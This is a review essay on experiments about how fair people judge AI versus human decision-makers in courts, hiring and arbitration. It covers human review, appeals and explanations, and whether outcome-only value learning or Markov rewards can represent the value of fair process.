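Judging by the published standard errors, the gap in perceived fairness between the human and the algorithm was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. The gap did not differ significantly between the refund, bail and sentencing stories, although a prison sentence involves higher stakes and more moral judgement than a refund for a smudged lens.

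In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together added 0.582 points, almost exactly the size of the gap between the human and the algorithm. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm that offered both and a human who offered neither, but this comparison gives the algorithm the better procedure. A hearing also improved ratings of the human judge, so it did not narrow the gap when both judges followed the same procedure. That gap was 0.516 points without a hearing and 0.645 with one, which was not a significant difference.

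The researchers also asked what participants believed about each judge. Statistically, the belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for 29% of the gap in the second experiment, and the belief that it had not considered all the relevant facts accounted for 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether John felt he could voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. These figures suggest that people prefer a human judge largely for an instrumental reason, which is that they expect better decisions from one.

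The usual limits of mediation analysis apply. Considering all the facts also overlaps with listening, since a judge who ignores what John says has missed some of the facts. Almost 30% of the gap remains unexplained and could reflect an objection to machine judges as such.

### Adding a human

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, varied what 264 people were told about who had made a legal decision. Participants rated an AI judge as less fair than a human one, both in the procedure it followed and in how it treated people. They rated a human and an AI working together about as fair as a human alone, although a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

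A much larger study supports this result. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely checked it. Among Black liberals, however, the gap only narrowed.

In both robot-court experiments John always lost, so the fairness gap might have been a reaction to bad news. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, avoided this problem by asking 1,598 Americans to judge procedures for policing, school admissions and refugee placement without knowing any results. Fully automated decisions got the lowest ratings, and decisions in which a human always did a separate analysis alongside the algorithm's got the highest. Participants rated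 a human who usually just relied on the algorithm as highly as a human working alone.

The large effect of a cursory human review is hard to explain if people mainly want accuracy and thoroughness. They may assume even an inattentive human would catch the worst mistakes. Or they may want a person to be responsible for the decision, whether or not that person improves it.

### When the label makes no difference

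People sometimes don't seem to mind whether a human or an AI decides. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran a field experiment in 39 courses at a German university, where 329 students stated which presentation or project topics they wanted. In some courses, the lecturers said they would assign the topics themselves, and paused for two or three minutes as if doing so. In others, the lecturers said an AI would decide and they themselves would have no say. In fact, the same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course.

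The students rated the process about equally fair whether the announced decision-maker was an AI or a human. For overall fairness, the data were about five times as likely if the decision-maker made no difference as under the alternative the researchers tested. Telling students that the process was fair didn't raise their ratings, but students who thought their own topic was favourable gave much higher ones.

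This experiment improves on the courtroom stories because the students received a real decision about themselves. But it doesn't rule out a gap as large as the one in the first robot-court experiment. On the questions about procedure alone, students rated the AI 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, that result from a sample of this size is compatible with a true gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also didn't control who got a good topic. They relied on students' own ratings of how favourable the result was, and a student who disliked the process may have liked the topic less for that reason.

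Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) dealt with this second problem in *AI Resource Allocation* by assigning the results at random. They told 929 people in Germany that an AI would allocate things like work tasks, garden plots and kindergarten places, then gave them what they wanted in half of the cases. People who got their choice rated both the procedure and the result as fairer, and getting their choice affected the ratings more than anything else the researchers varied. The study can't show whether the decision-maker matters, though, because participants were told that an AI made every decision.

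### Reactions to good and bad news

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me*, used fairness heuristic theory to predict when people would distinguish between human and AI decision-makers. They argued that people who get a good result have little reason to examine who decided it, while those who get a bad result look for signs of bias. An AI may then seem less biased because people think of it as having no emotions.

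In the first two experiments, participants imagined that either a human resources manager or an AI system settled their dispute with a colleague over credit or a bonus. The table shows how much fairer they rated the AI than the manager on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | After losing | After winning |
|---|---|---|
| 177 students in Asia | +0.72 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| 421 American adults | +0.53 | −0.31 (not significant) |

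Two further experiments, in which participants imagined causing a car accident at work, gave a similar result. They judged the AI fairer than the manager when it dismissed them, but not when it suspended them or let them off. In another experiment, 218 students did a real clicking task and were all told to do five more practice rounds. They too thought the decision fairer when it supposedly came from an AI. Their belief that the AI was unemotional helped to explain this, but their belief that it was objective did not.

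If people use the absence of emotion as a clue to fairness, they should rely on it less when they learn that AI can be biased. In the last experiment, which had 1,092 participants, Choi and Chao warned one of three groups that algorithms can copy the biases of human managers, and concluded that the warning reduced the AI's advantage. But their analysis compares each group with the average of all three, so it doesn't directly test whether the warning had an effect. The published coefficients imply that people rated the AI 0.29 points above the manager without the warning and 0.16 points above with it.

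*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin et al., 2022) reports eleven studies of decisions such as whether to accept an application. People reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, and the difference was smaller for rejections. The researchers explain that people find it easier to take credit for a good result when a human decides it. This is close to the relational model, since an applicant may learn more about her worth from a person's approval than from a program's.

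In both sets of results, AI compares better with humans after bad news than after good news. The results differ on whether AI is rated higher than humans after bad news. Choi and Chao suggest that this is because applicants hope to gain something new, while employees in a dispute fear losing what they have, but they did not test this explanation.

### Impartial but inattentive

How fair people judge AI to be also depends on the aspect of fairness. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to compare a human resources manager with an AI that would decide on their job application. On average, they rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial). Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to make the decision.

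Participants who chose the manager did so partly because they thought this would give them a better chance of getting the job. One complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". In later experiments, preferences shifted towards AI when participants learned that the human might be biased. So people value impartiality, but many would give it up for a decision-maker they hope to win over. An applicant who chooses the manager for this reason is thinking about the result, even though her choice looks like a preference about procedure.

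AI does worse on attention to the individual. Claudy and colleagues describe an early result by Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), who found that people thought algorithmic hiring and layoff decisions less fair because algorithms seemed to reduce people to numbers and miss their context. In terms of Leventhal's rules, people credit AI with suppressing bias but doubt that it uses all the relevant information. The driver might trust an AI not to favour richer streets, but worry that it would ignore the fallen branch hiding the street sign.

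How much people value a machine's impartiality depends on what they expect from the human alternative. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had few Black officers. But employers can't gain the same advantage just by saying that their AI is unbiased. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people were accepted or rejected after an application exercise. The researchers, Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler, warn that applicants don't believe such claims.

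### Why do the findings conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask. Choi and Chao asked whether the decision-maker was fair, unbiased and impartial, and the last two describe the quality people most credit AI with having. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked only whether the procedure was fair, so participants could also consider whether the judge had missed something. This difference may help explain why people who read about a bad result preferred the AI in Choi and Chao's experiments and the human in the other set.

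The kind of task also matters, though not consistently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that public employees in a 2021 study by Nagtegaal considered humans fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms fairer for simple ones. The German participants in the allocation study also rated AI as fairer when they saw the task as mechanical. But Araujo and colleagues found in 2020 that people judged algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, as with criminal charges rather than parking fines. The robot-court experiments found a similar gap for refunds and prison sentences.

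People may also judge fairness differently when the case is their own. Participants in the robot-court experiments observed John's case, while Choi and Chao's participants imagined or received a decision about themselves. An observer can consider whether machines should be judges in general, while someone who has just lost may care more about whether the decision-maker was against her. These studies also differed in their settings and questions, so comparing them can't show how much it matters whose case it is.

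People don't always prefer a human decision-maker when something real is at stake. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan studied decisions about how to redistribute people's earnings. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, 60% of participants preferred an AI to make the decision, but participants rated its decisions less satisfying and less fair than a human's. This is another case where people's choice of procedure doesn't match their later reaction to it.

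Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a much larger field experiment, which randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Poets&Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* reports that 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI, and that those interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer.

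These applicants were seeking real jobs, so their choices are better evidence than answers about an imagined application. But humans made the hiring decisions. The AI controlled the questions and gathered the evidence, which is closer to process control than to decision control. Applicants may also have chosen the AI because it was convenient or they expected to do better, so the 78% doesn't show that they thought it fairer.

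The date of a study may also matter. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data in September 2020 and March 2021, when few people had used a capable conversational AI. If the gap depends on beliefs about accuracy, it should shrink as people see these systems make good decisions. The gap was still present in the studies published in 2026, which include new experiments on the same three kinds of legal case.

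Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence*, asked 250 Chinese seventh-graders to imagine losing points on their mathematics homework. Students thought the mark was fairer when their teacher gave it than when an AI did, and the gap was wider when the lost points were explained. However, each of the four versions of the story went to a single school class, so differences between the classes could account for the result.

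Comparing studies from different years can't show whether opinion has changed, because their participants and questions differ. A better test would be to give a new sample the original stories with the same wording. Even then, someone answering in 2020 may have taken "an algorithm" to mean a statistical formula, while someone answering now may think of a system that can hold a conversation.

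## Which procedural features do people want from an AI decision-maker?

A city that uses an AI system to rule on parking fines still has to decide whether to explain each ruling, pay an outside firm to check the system for bias, or let drivers appeal to a person. If drivers want these features only because the system makes mistakes, they should care less about them as it becomes more accurate. If they have other reasons, a more accurate system won't make up for removing them.

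### Choosing between hiring systems

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each. For each pair, participants chose the system they would rather have evaluate them.

The researchers varied six features of the systems independently and at random. The error rate, or the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, was 10%, 20% or 30%. Either the AI or a human made the decision. The other four features were an explanation, the option to request a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent bias audit. The table shows how much each change raised the percentage of people who chose a system, averaged over all the other features.

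| Change | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |
| Error rate of 10% instead of 30% | 28.5 |

Having a human make the decision mattered most, with an average effect of 27.2 points across the two versions. That is about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, although the comparison depends on the range the researchers chose, since a cut from 20% to 10% was worth half as much. The audit mattered least, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, because it checks for bias against groups and gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the decision.

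### Do applicants want an appeal only to correct mistakes?

These figures alone don't show why people want an appeal. If they want it only to reverse wrongful rejections, they should value it more when wrongful rejections are more common. For example, if reviewers correct half of all wrongful rejections, an appeal helps 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when 10% are wrongly rejected, and 15 when 30% are.

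In the experiment, each one-percentage-point reduction in the error rate was worth about 1.4 points to people. An appeal that corrects half the mistakes should therefore be worth about 7 points at the low error rate and 21 at the high one, a rise of 14.

A real rise can fail to reach statistical significance if the experiment is too small. Wang and colleagues therefore decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points in either direction as negligible, and checked whether the 90% confidence interval fell within that range.

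| Feature | Change in value as errors rise from 10% to 30% (points) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 |
| Opt-out | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 |
| Explanation | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 |
| Bias audit | 1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 |
| Human decision | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |

The value of an appeal hardly changed with the error rate. Even an increase of 2.2 points, the top of the confidence interval, is what we would expect if applicants thought reviewers would correct only about 8% of wrongful rejections. An appeal that weak would be worth about 1 point at the low error rate, but applicants valued the appeal at 15. The audit result is less convincing because the audit was worth only 6.6 points at the low error rate, so an increase of almost half would still fall within the confidence interval.

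A human decision was the only feature outside the range, and its value fell as errors rose, the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts. But the fall was not significant in a second statistical model, so Wang and colleagues don't draw conclusions from it. They also compared the two kinds of human decision, one where the AI only makes suggestions and one where it screens applications first. In the first, a human sees the applications the AI would have rejected, which should matter more when the AI makes more mistakes. Applicants preferred this arrangement, but no more strongly at high error rates.

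### Other explanations

Wang and colleagues point out that when a system makes many mistakes, applicants may doubt that appeals work. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system's true error rate is lower than stated. Either belief could cancel out the expected rise.

There are two further possibilities. The stated error rate covered only qualified applicants, but an appeal gives every rejected applicant another chance, including those the system was right to reject. Someone who simply wants the job would value that chance however accurate the system is. People shown a six-row table may also just count the attractive features without working out how they affect each other. The opt-out gives some reason to suspect this. A right to ask for a human evaluation should be worth less when a human already makes the decision, but applicants valued it equally either way.

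The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the simplest instrumental account, in which people value an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it corrects, but weaker evidence that they value an appeal for its own sake. Wang and colleagues say the same pattern could come from a concern for standing or dignity, or from distrust of unaccountable systems. An experiment that told applicants how often reviewers overturn rejections, and told one group that they never do, would be closer to the older comparison between having a say before a decision and having one after it.

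Other research that Wang and colleagues cite is mixed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much. But Nussberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people thought it less important to understand an AI's decisions when the AI was more accurate, although they valued understanding at every level of accuracy.

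The hiring choices were also hypothetical. Respondents had to choose one of the two systems, and appealing took no time or effort. Real job seekers may apply to employers whose methods they object to. In the same survey, 7.8% of respondents doubted that employers have the right to decide this way but said they would probably apply anyway. A large number of applications therefore doesn't prove that people accept an employer's system.

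### A human in name only

In the 2026 judging experiments by Chen and colleagues, even a cursory review by a human was enough to earn the high approval people give to human decisions.

They warn that this creates a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Imagine that the city's AI system wrongly upholds 100 fines. A careful reviewer might catch 60 of them, and one who spends ten seconds on each case might catch 5. If drivers think both reviews are equally fair, the city can save money by hiring the hurried reviewer without losing drivers' approval. Drivers could tell the two apart only if they learned how often reviewers change rulings.

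Even a conscientious reviewer may not help. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which people deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, and one in which human intervention made decisions less accurate.

Human review removed the fairness gap between algorithms and human judges completely among White participants and among conservatives, but it had a weaker effect among Black liberals and didn't close the gap. An earlier version of the study, with about 4,800 observations, found that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Distrust of human judges could explain the smaller gap, but not why human review failed to close it. Black liberals may have been more worried that the algorithm was biased and that a reviewer would let the bias through, but the published summaries don't report a test of this.

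Human oversight does not always improve fairness ratings. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) described an automated loan decision to 267 people and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the result. They found no evidence that oversight affected how fair the process seemed. Further analyses suggested that oversight could make the process seem less consistent and more biased.

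The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. The human's role may also matter. In the loan study, a human was there to catch the system's mistakes, while in the hiring and judging experiments, a human had the final say. If this explains the different results, people may care less about having someone check the machine than about having a person make the decision and be responsible for it. None of these experiments directly compares the two roles.

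### Contesting a decision and getting reasons for it

The right to contest a loan decision improved perceptions of procedural fairness. An explanation of the decision separately affected whether people felt the lender had given them adequate information. Yurrita and colleagues argue that the two features depend on each other in practice, because a borrower who doesn't know why the bank refused her has little basis for contesting the decision.

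But some participants who could appeal still gave low ratings for their chance to express their views and influence the result. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several ways of appealing an algorithm's decision improved perceived fairness. People in the loan study also wanted things that are hard to combine. They wanted human involvement but also a quick answer, and they wanted the lender to apply the same standards to everyone but also consider their personal circumstances.

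Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, looked more closely at explanations. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about daycare, university admission and moving a refugee to another city. In the daycare case, a mother learned that her daughter could not have a place at a bilingual centre. Some decision letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

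The letters gave either no reason or one of four kinds. An empty reason was only a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. A general reason listed the criteria. The other two kinds listed the criteria and also explained either what had caused the result in the individual case, such as a lack of places at the centres the mother had chosen, or what would have changed it, such as considering centres further away. The table shows how much each kind raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason.

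| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What caused the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| What would have changed it | 0.74 | 1.10 |

Individual reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones. The gap between the two was about 0.2 points when letters gave individual reasons, and at least 0.47 with any other kind of letter. In the university case, individual reasons almost closed the gap. In the robot-court experiments, by contrast, a hearing improved ratings of human and algorithmic judges by about the same amount. Perhaps individual reasons ease the common worry that a machine has ignored the details of a case, which people worry about less often with officials.

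The reasons may also have changed what people thought of the result. A mother who learns that the centres are full can see that no official could have given her a place. The ratings can't separate these effects because Henning and Langenbach averaged answers about the decision with answers about the applicant's treatment. The two sets of answers were closely correlated (.88).

The empty reason raised the ratings of both humans and machines, even though it told people nothing that they could not have assumed. That should worry anyone who uses such ratings to judge a procedure. The researchers, not a working AI system, wrote the individual reasons. A real system could give people a specific and convincing reason that had little to do with how it reached its decision.

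### Can people feel heard by an AI?

Having a say depends partly on whether people think someone has understood them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, separated the content of a reply from who people thought had written it. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

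So a machine can write replies that make people feel heard, but that feeling depends partly on believing that a person is listening. This fits the relational model, since people may learn little from a program's attention about how their group regards them. However, those replies offered emotional support, and their writers had no power over the recipients. A driver at a hearing wants the officer to consider her photographs more than she wants his sympathy.

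### What an AI arbitrator offers the parties

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings for disputes that people agree to keep out of court, now has a procedure for showing people that an AI system has understood their case. It opened an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes in November 2025 and has since extended it to commercial disputes. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service handles only two-party cases that depend on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

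The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the steps, in a version that took effect on 18 February 2026:

1. Each party submits its arguments and evidence in writing, and each can respond to the other's claims.
2. The AI system summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.
3. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
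4. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

The second step is unusual because people in an ordinary hearing seldom learn what the decision-maker has understood until the ruling. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that the association added the step because parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator has not properly understood their case. It also lets a party point out a mistake before it affects the award.

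Parties can check the summary to confirm that the system recorded a point, such as a driver's claim that a branch covered the street sign, but they can't tell whether the point affected the ruling. They also can't question a witness or speak to the arbitrator. Once the award is final, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors, so the service offers no appeal like the one job seekers valued, though ordinary arbitration rarely allows one either.

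The human arbitrator has full authority to change the result, but the parties can't tell how much he uses it because they never see the system's analysis of the main issues or its draft award. The association's rules say that the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", while its website says the tool does not make case decisions. This doesn't mean that the human review is a formality, but outsiders can't rule that out unless the association publishes figures such as how often arbitrators reverse the draft.

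### What European law requires

Parties choose this kind of arbitration, but many people have no choice about facing an automated decision. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed, for example because the person has consented, that person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

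Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, so organisations have a legal as well as a reputational motive for human-washing. European data protection authorities have said that the article still covers decisions with only token human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues noted in 2023 that the regulation does not explicitly guarantee a right to an explanation. In February 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them.

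The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for recruitment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As Henning and Langenbach note, the Act also gives people a right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, but does not specify what form the explanation should take.

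Wang and colleagues distinguish rights that an applicant can use from oversight that happens without her. The right to contest a rejection is an example of the first, and the oversight required by the AI Act is an example of the second. New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies mainly on a bias audit, the feature that job seekers valued least. The audit can still be a useful safeguard, since it can reveal discrimination that no single applicant could detect. The city also requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but doesn't require them to provide one.

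## Can a system that learns only from outcomes capture the value of fair process?

Engineers could write rules for the city's AI system by hand, or have it learn what people want from data such as their past choices and ratings. What it can learn depends on what the data include. If the data show who paid a fine but not how the ruling was made, the system can learn nothing about hearings except how they affect fines.

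### An outcome-only learner

Outcome-only value learning means inferring what people want as a function of end results, with no term for how they came about. The learner fits a function U(o), the value of each result o, to the data. It then estimates how likely each result is after each possible action a, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = the sum, over all results o, of P(o | a) × U(o)

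In an invented example, a wrong ruling causes a loss of 10 units and a hearing uses staff time worth 1 unit. Hearings reduce the error rate from 12% to 7%, so each one prevents a loss of 0.5 units on average.

| Cost per driver | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Staff time | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total for the outcome-only learner | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Total if being heard is itself worth 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

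The outcome-only learner drops hearings because dropping them saves 0.5 per driver. A learner with a separate process term keeps hearings if that term is worth more than 0.5, as in the last row.

The outcome-only learner gives hearings credit for the errors they prevent, and it would keep them if they prevented errors worth 1.5. But if two drivers get the same ruling at the same cost, it has to treat them as equally well off, even if only one of them had a hearing.

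Leaving out the process can also distort what the system learns about results. In the earlier invented ratings of the hearing officer, cancelling a fine raised the rating by 4 points after an unfair hearing and by 2 after a fair one. Suppose that in the system's data, every winner had a fair hearing and gave a 7, and every loser had an unfair one and gave a 2. The system would attribute the whole 5-point difference to cancelling the fine. It may then cancel fines that drivers deserve, to produce satisfaction that came partly from the fairness of the hearing.

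People tend to choose procedures based on the result they expect, but judge them afterwards by how they were treated. A system that learns from people's choices will therefore probably give process less weight than one that learns from their later ratings.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a preference that no function of final results can represent. It arises when two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. In the version in *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023), the good is a donated kidney, and two patients need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to one of them, because the toss gives both what Diamond called a "fair shake".

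Let u be the value of one patient receiving the kidney, which is the same for either patient. Then:

EU(give it to A) = u

EU(toss a coin) = ½u + ½u = u

The toss is exactly as good as giving the kidney to A. Assigning different values to the two outcomes wouldn't make the toss the best option. If it were better for A to receive the kidney than for B to, the toss would be worse than giving it to A, because the average of two unequal numbers is lower than the larger one.

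Diamond was criticising John Harsanyi's 1955 argument, which used expected utility theory to defend ranking social policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, respond by keeping the theory for individuals but dropping it for society. They calculate each person's expected utility, then combine the results with a formula that rewards equality. A simple example is W = a + b + ab, where a and b are the two patients' expected utilities and receiving the kidney is worth 1. Giving the kidney to A scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, while tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25.

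Eyal argues in *Against Fair Chances* that equalising people's prospects has no value in itself. Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that giving moral weight to artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies. If they are right, a system that learns only from outcomes makes no mistake by ignoring fair chances. But a system meant to learn what people value should at least be able to represent a preference that many of them hold. In laboratory games, people have accepted a fair lottery as a substitute for an equal share.

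Diamond's case is about chances, so it doesn't directly show that people value being heard. A hearing can leave a driver's chances unchanged and still matter to her. In both cases, a record of who received what leaves out something people care about.

### Putting the process into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome defended expected utility theory in 1991 by describing outcomes more fully. "A receives the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "A receives the kidney because the doctor picked her". If either patient receiving the kidney is worth u and a fair toss adds f, tossing the coin is worth u + f, which is more than the u from the doctor picking a patient.

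A similar example from the economist Mark Machina, about a mother with one treat and two children, shows why the description has to include the past. Suppose she tosses a coin and the older child wins. If only the future counts, she faces the same choice as before, so she has the same reason to toss again and could go on forever. If she also counts the fair chance both children have already had, she can hand over the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that people who value fair chances need not act inconsistently over time, because a choice can reasonably depend on more than what could still happen.

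This solution can make the theory fit any behaviour. Suppose an officer holds hearings only on Tuesdays. A theorist can say that he values "a ruling after a Tuesday hearing" more than "a ruling after a Wednesday hearing", and could explain any other choice of day in the same way. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

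Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This would allow the fair toss and probably exclude the Tuesdays. Baccelli and Mongin object that "rational" is ambiguous, since it can mean either consistent with a person's other preferences or justified. They also point out, following the philosopher James Dreier, that a reason that would justify a choice may not be the person's actual reason. A doctor might toss a coin because she can't bear to decide, without caring about fairness.

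In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts redescribing outcomes without limits. In his view, utility should represent everything a person ultimately cares about, however unreasonable, and a general theory of how to pursue goals should fit any behaviour, because someone could have the goal of behaving in just that way. He thinks the disagreement is largely verbal, since economists use "utility" for something narrower that helps them predict what people will buy.

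A learning system has to predict what people will want in new cases, so even if Schwarz is right about the theory, it needs some limit on how finely it distinguishes outcomes. If it treats every past ruling as a unique kind of outcome, it has no basis for valuing the next one. Engineers can instead add one feature, such as whether the driver had a hearing before the ruling, and check whether it improves the system's predictions about new drivers. Leventhal's six rules suggest other features to try.

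### Rewards for states and rewards for histories

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Engineers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A history-based reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

A Markov reward can capture the simplest process value, because holding a hearing is an action and engineers can reward it directly. Capturing process value is harder when the value of one step depends on an earlier one. In the schedules experiment, for example, students thought it was fairer to have a say before the decision than after it. If the state records only that a ruling is due, the reward for ruling can't depend on whether the system has already heard the driver.

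Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

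Leventhal's consistency rule can create the same difficulty. Suppose the city's system rules on two identical cases, one after the other. The state shows only which case the system is deciding, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards for the two rulings. Upholding both fines or canceling both would be fair, but treating the drivers differently would not.

- For upholding both fines to beat upholding only the first, upholding the second fine must earn more than cancelling it.
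- For cancelling both fines to beat cancelling only the first, cancelling the second fine must earn more than upholding it.

No reward can satisfy both conditions. But if the state also records the ruling in the first case, engineers can reward the system for matching it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) report in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that Abel and others resolved one of their own examples similarly, by constructing a richer state.

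These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and it could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

Bowling and colleagues show that a history-based reward is much more flexible. If someone's preferences over whole histories satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function u represents them. The reward for each step is then the change in utility that it brings:

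reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

A system can't remember every possible history and learn a separate value for each, because even 20 events that each either happen or don't can produce more than a million histories. This is one reason Abel and colleagues concentrated on Markov rewards.

A system seldom needs the whole history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which keep just enough memory to turn a history-based reward into a Markov one. In its example, an agent has to find equipment, then mine gold or platinum, and gets its reward only when it reaches a market. The machine tracks which of these stages the agent has completed. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that adding the machine's current state to the agent's observations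 makes the problem Markovian again.

The method suits procedures because they consist largely of taking the right steps in the right order, though neither paper is about fairness. For parking fines, the machine could start in a state called "not heard" and move to "heard" once the system has considered the driver's evidence. The system would earn the process reward for a ruling only in the "heard" state.

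An officer's open-mindedness is a harder feature of a fair hearing to capture. A driver may want an officer who would have cancelled her fine if her photographs had been convincing. If they are not convincing, an open-minded officer and one who has already decided may act identically. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate them. Over many cases, however, some drivers will have convincing photographs, and the two officers will rule differently. Engineers can therefore reward open-mindedness across a varied set of cases, even though no single case reveals it.

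The research on fair process is therefore a reason to avoid describing outcomes too narrowly, but not an argument against utility functions as such. A utility function can assign value to a hearing if the description of the outcome includes the hearing, but it can't account for features of the process that nobody recorded.

### Three readings of the evidence, three designs

What engineers should add depends on why people value fair process.

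| Why people value fair process | What the system needs | What happens to the value of hearings as drivers become sure that rulings are correct |
|---|---|---|
| For its results | Better predictions of results | It falls as hearings prevent fewer errors |
| As information | A model of what people are unsure about | It falls, unless hearings also tell drivers something else |
| For its own sake | A separate process term or a constraint | It stays the same |

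On the instrumental reading, the outcome-only learner has the right design but may have poor estimates. The 0.5 in the worked example covers only errors. If hearings also lead drivers to pay sooner or file fewer appeals, a model that included those results might keep the hearings. If it still dropped them, nobody would lose anything of value on this reading. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the instrumental reading, because applicants valued an appeal about equally at every error rate.

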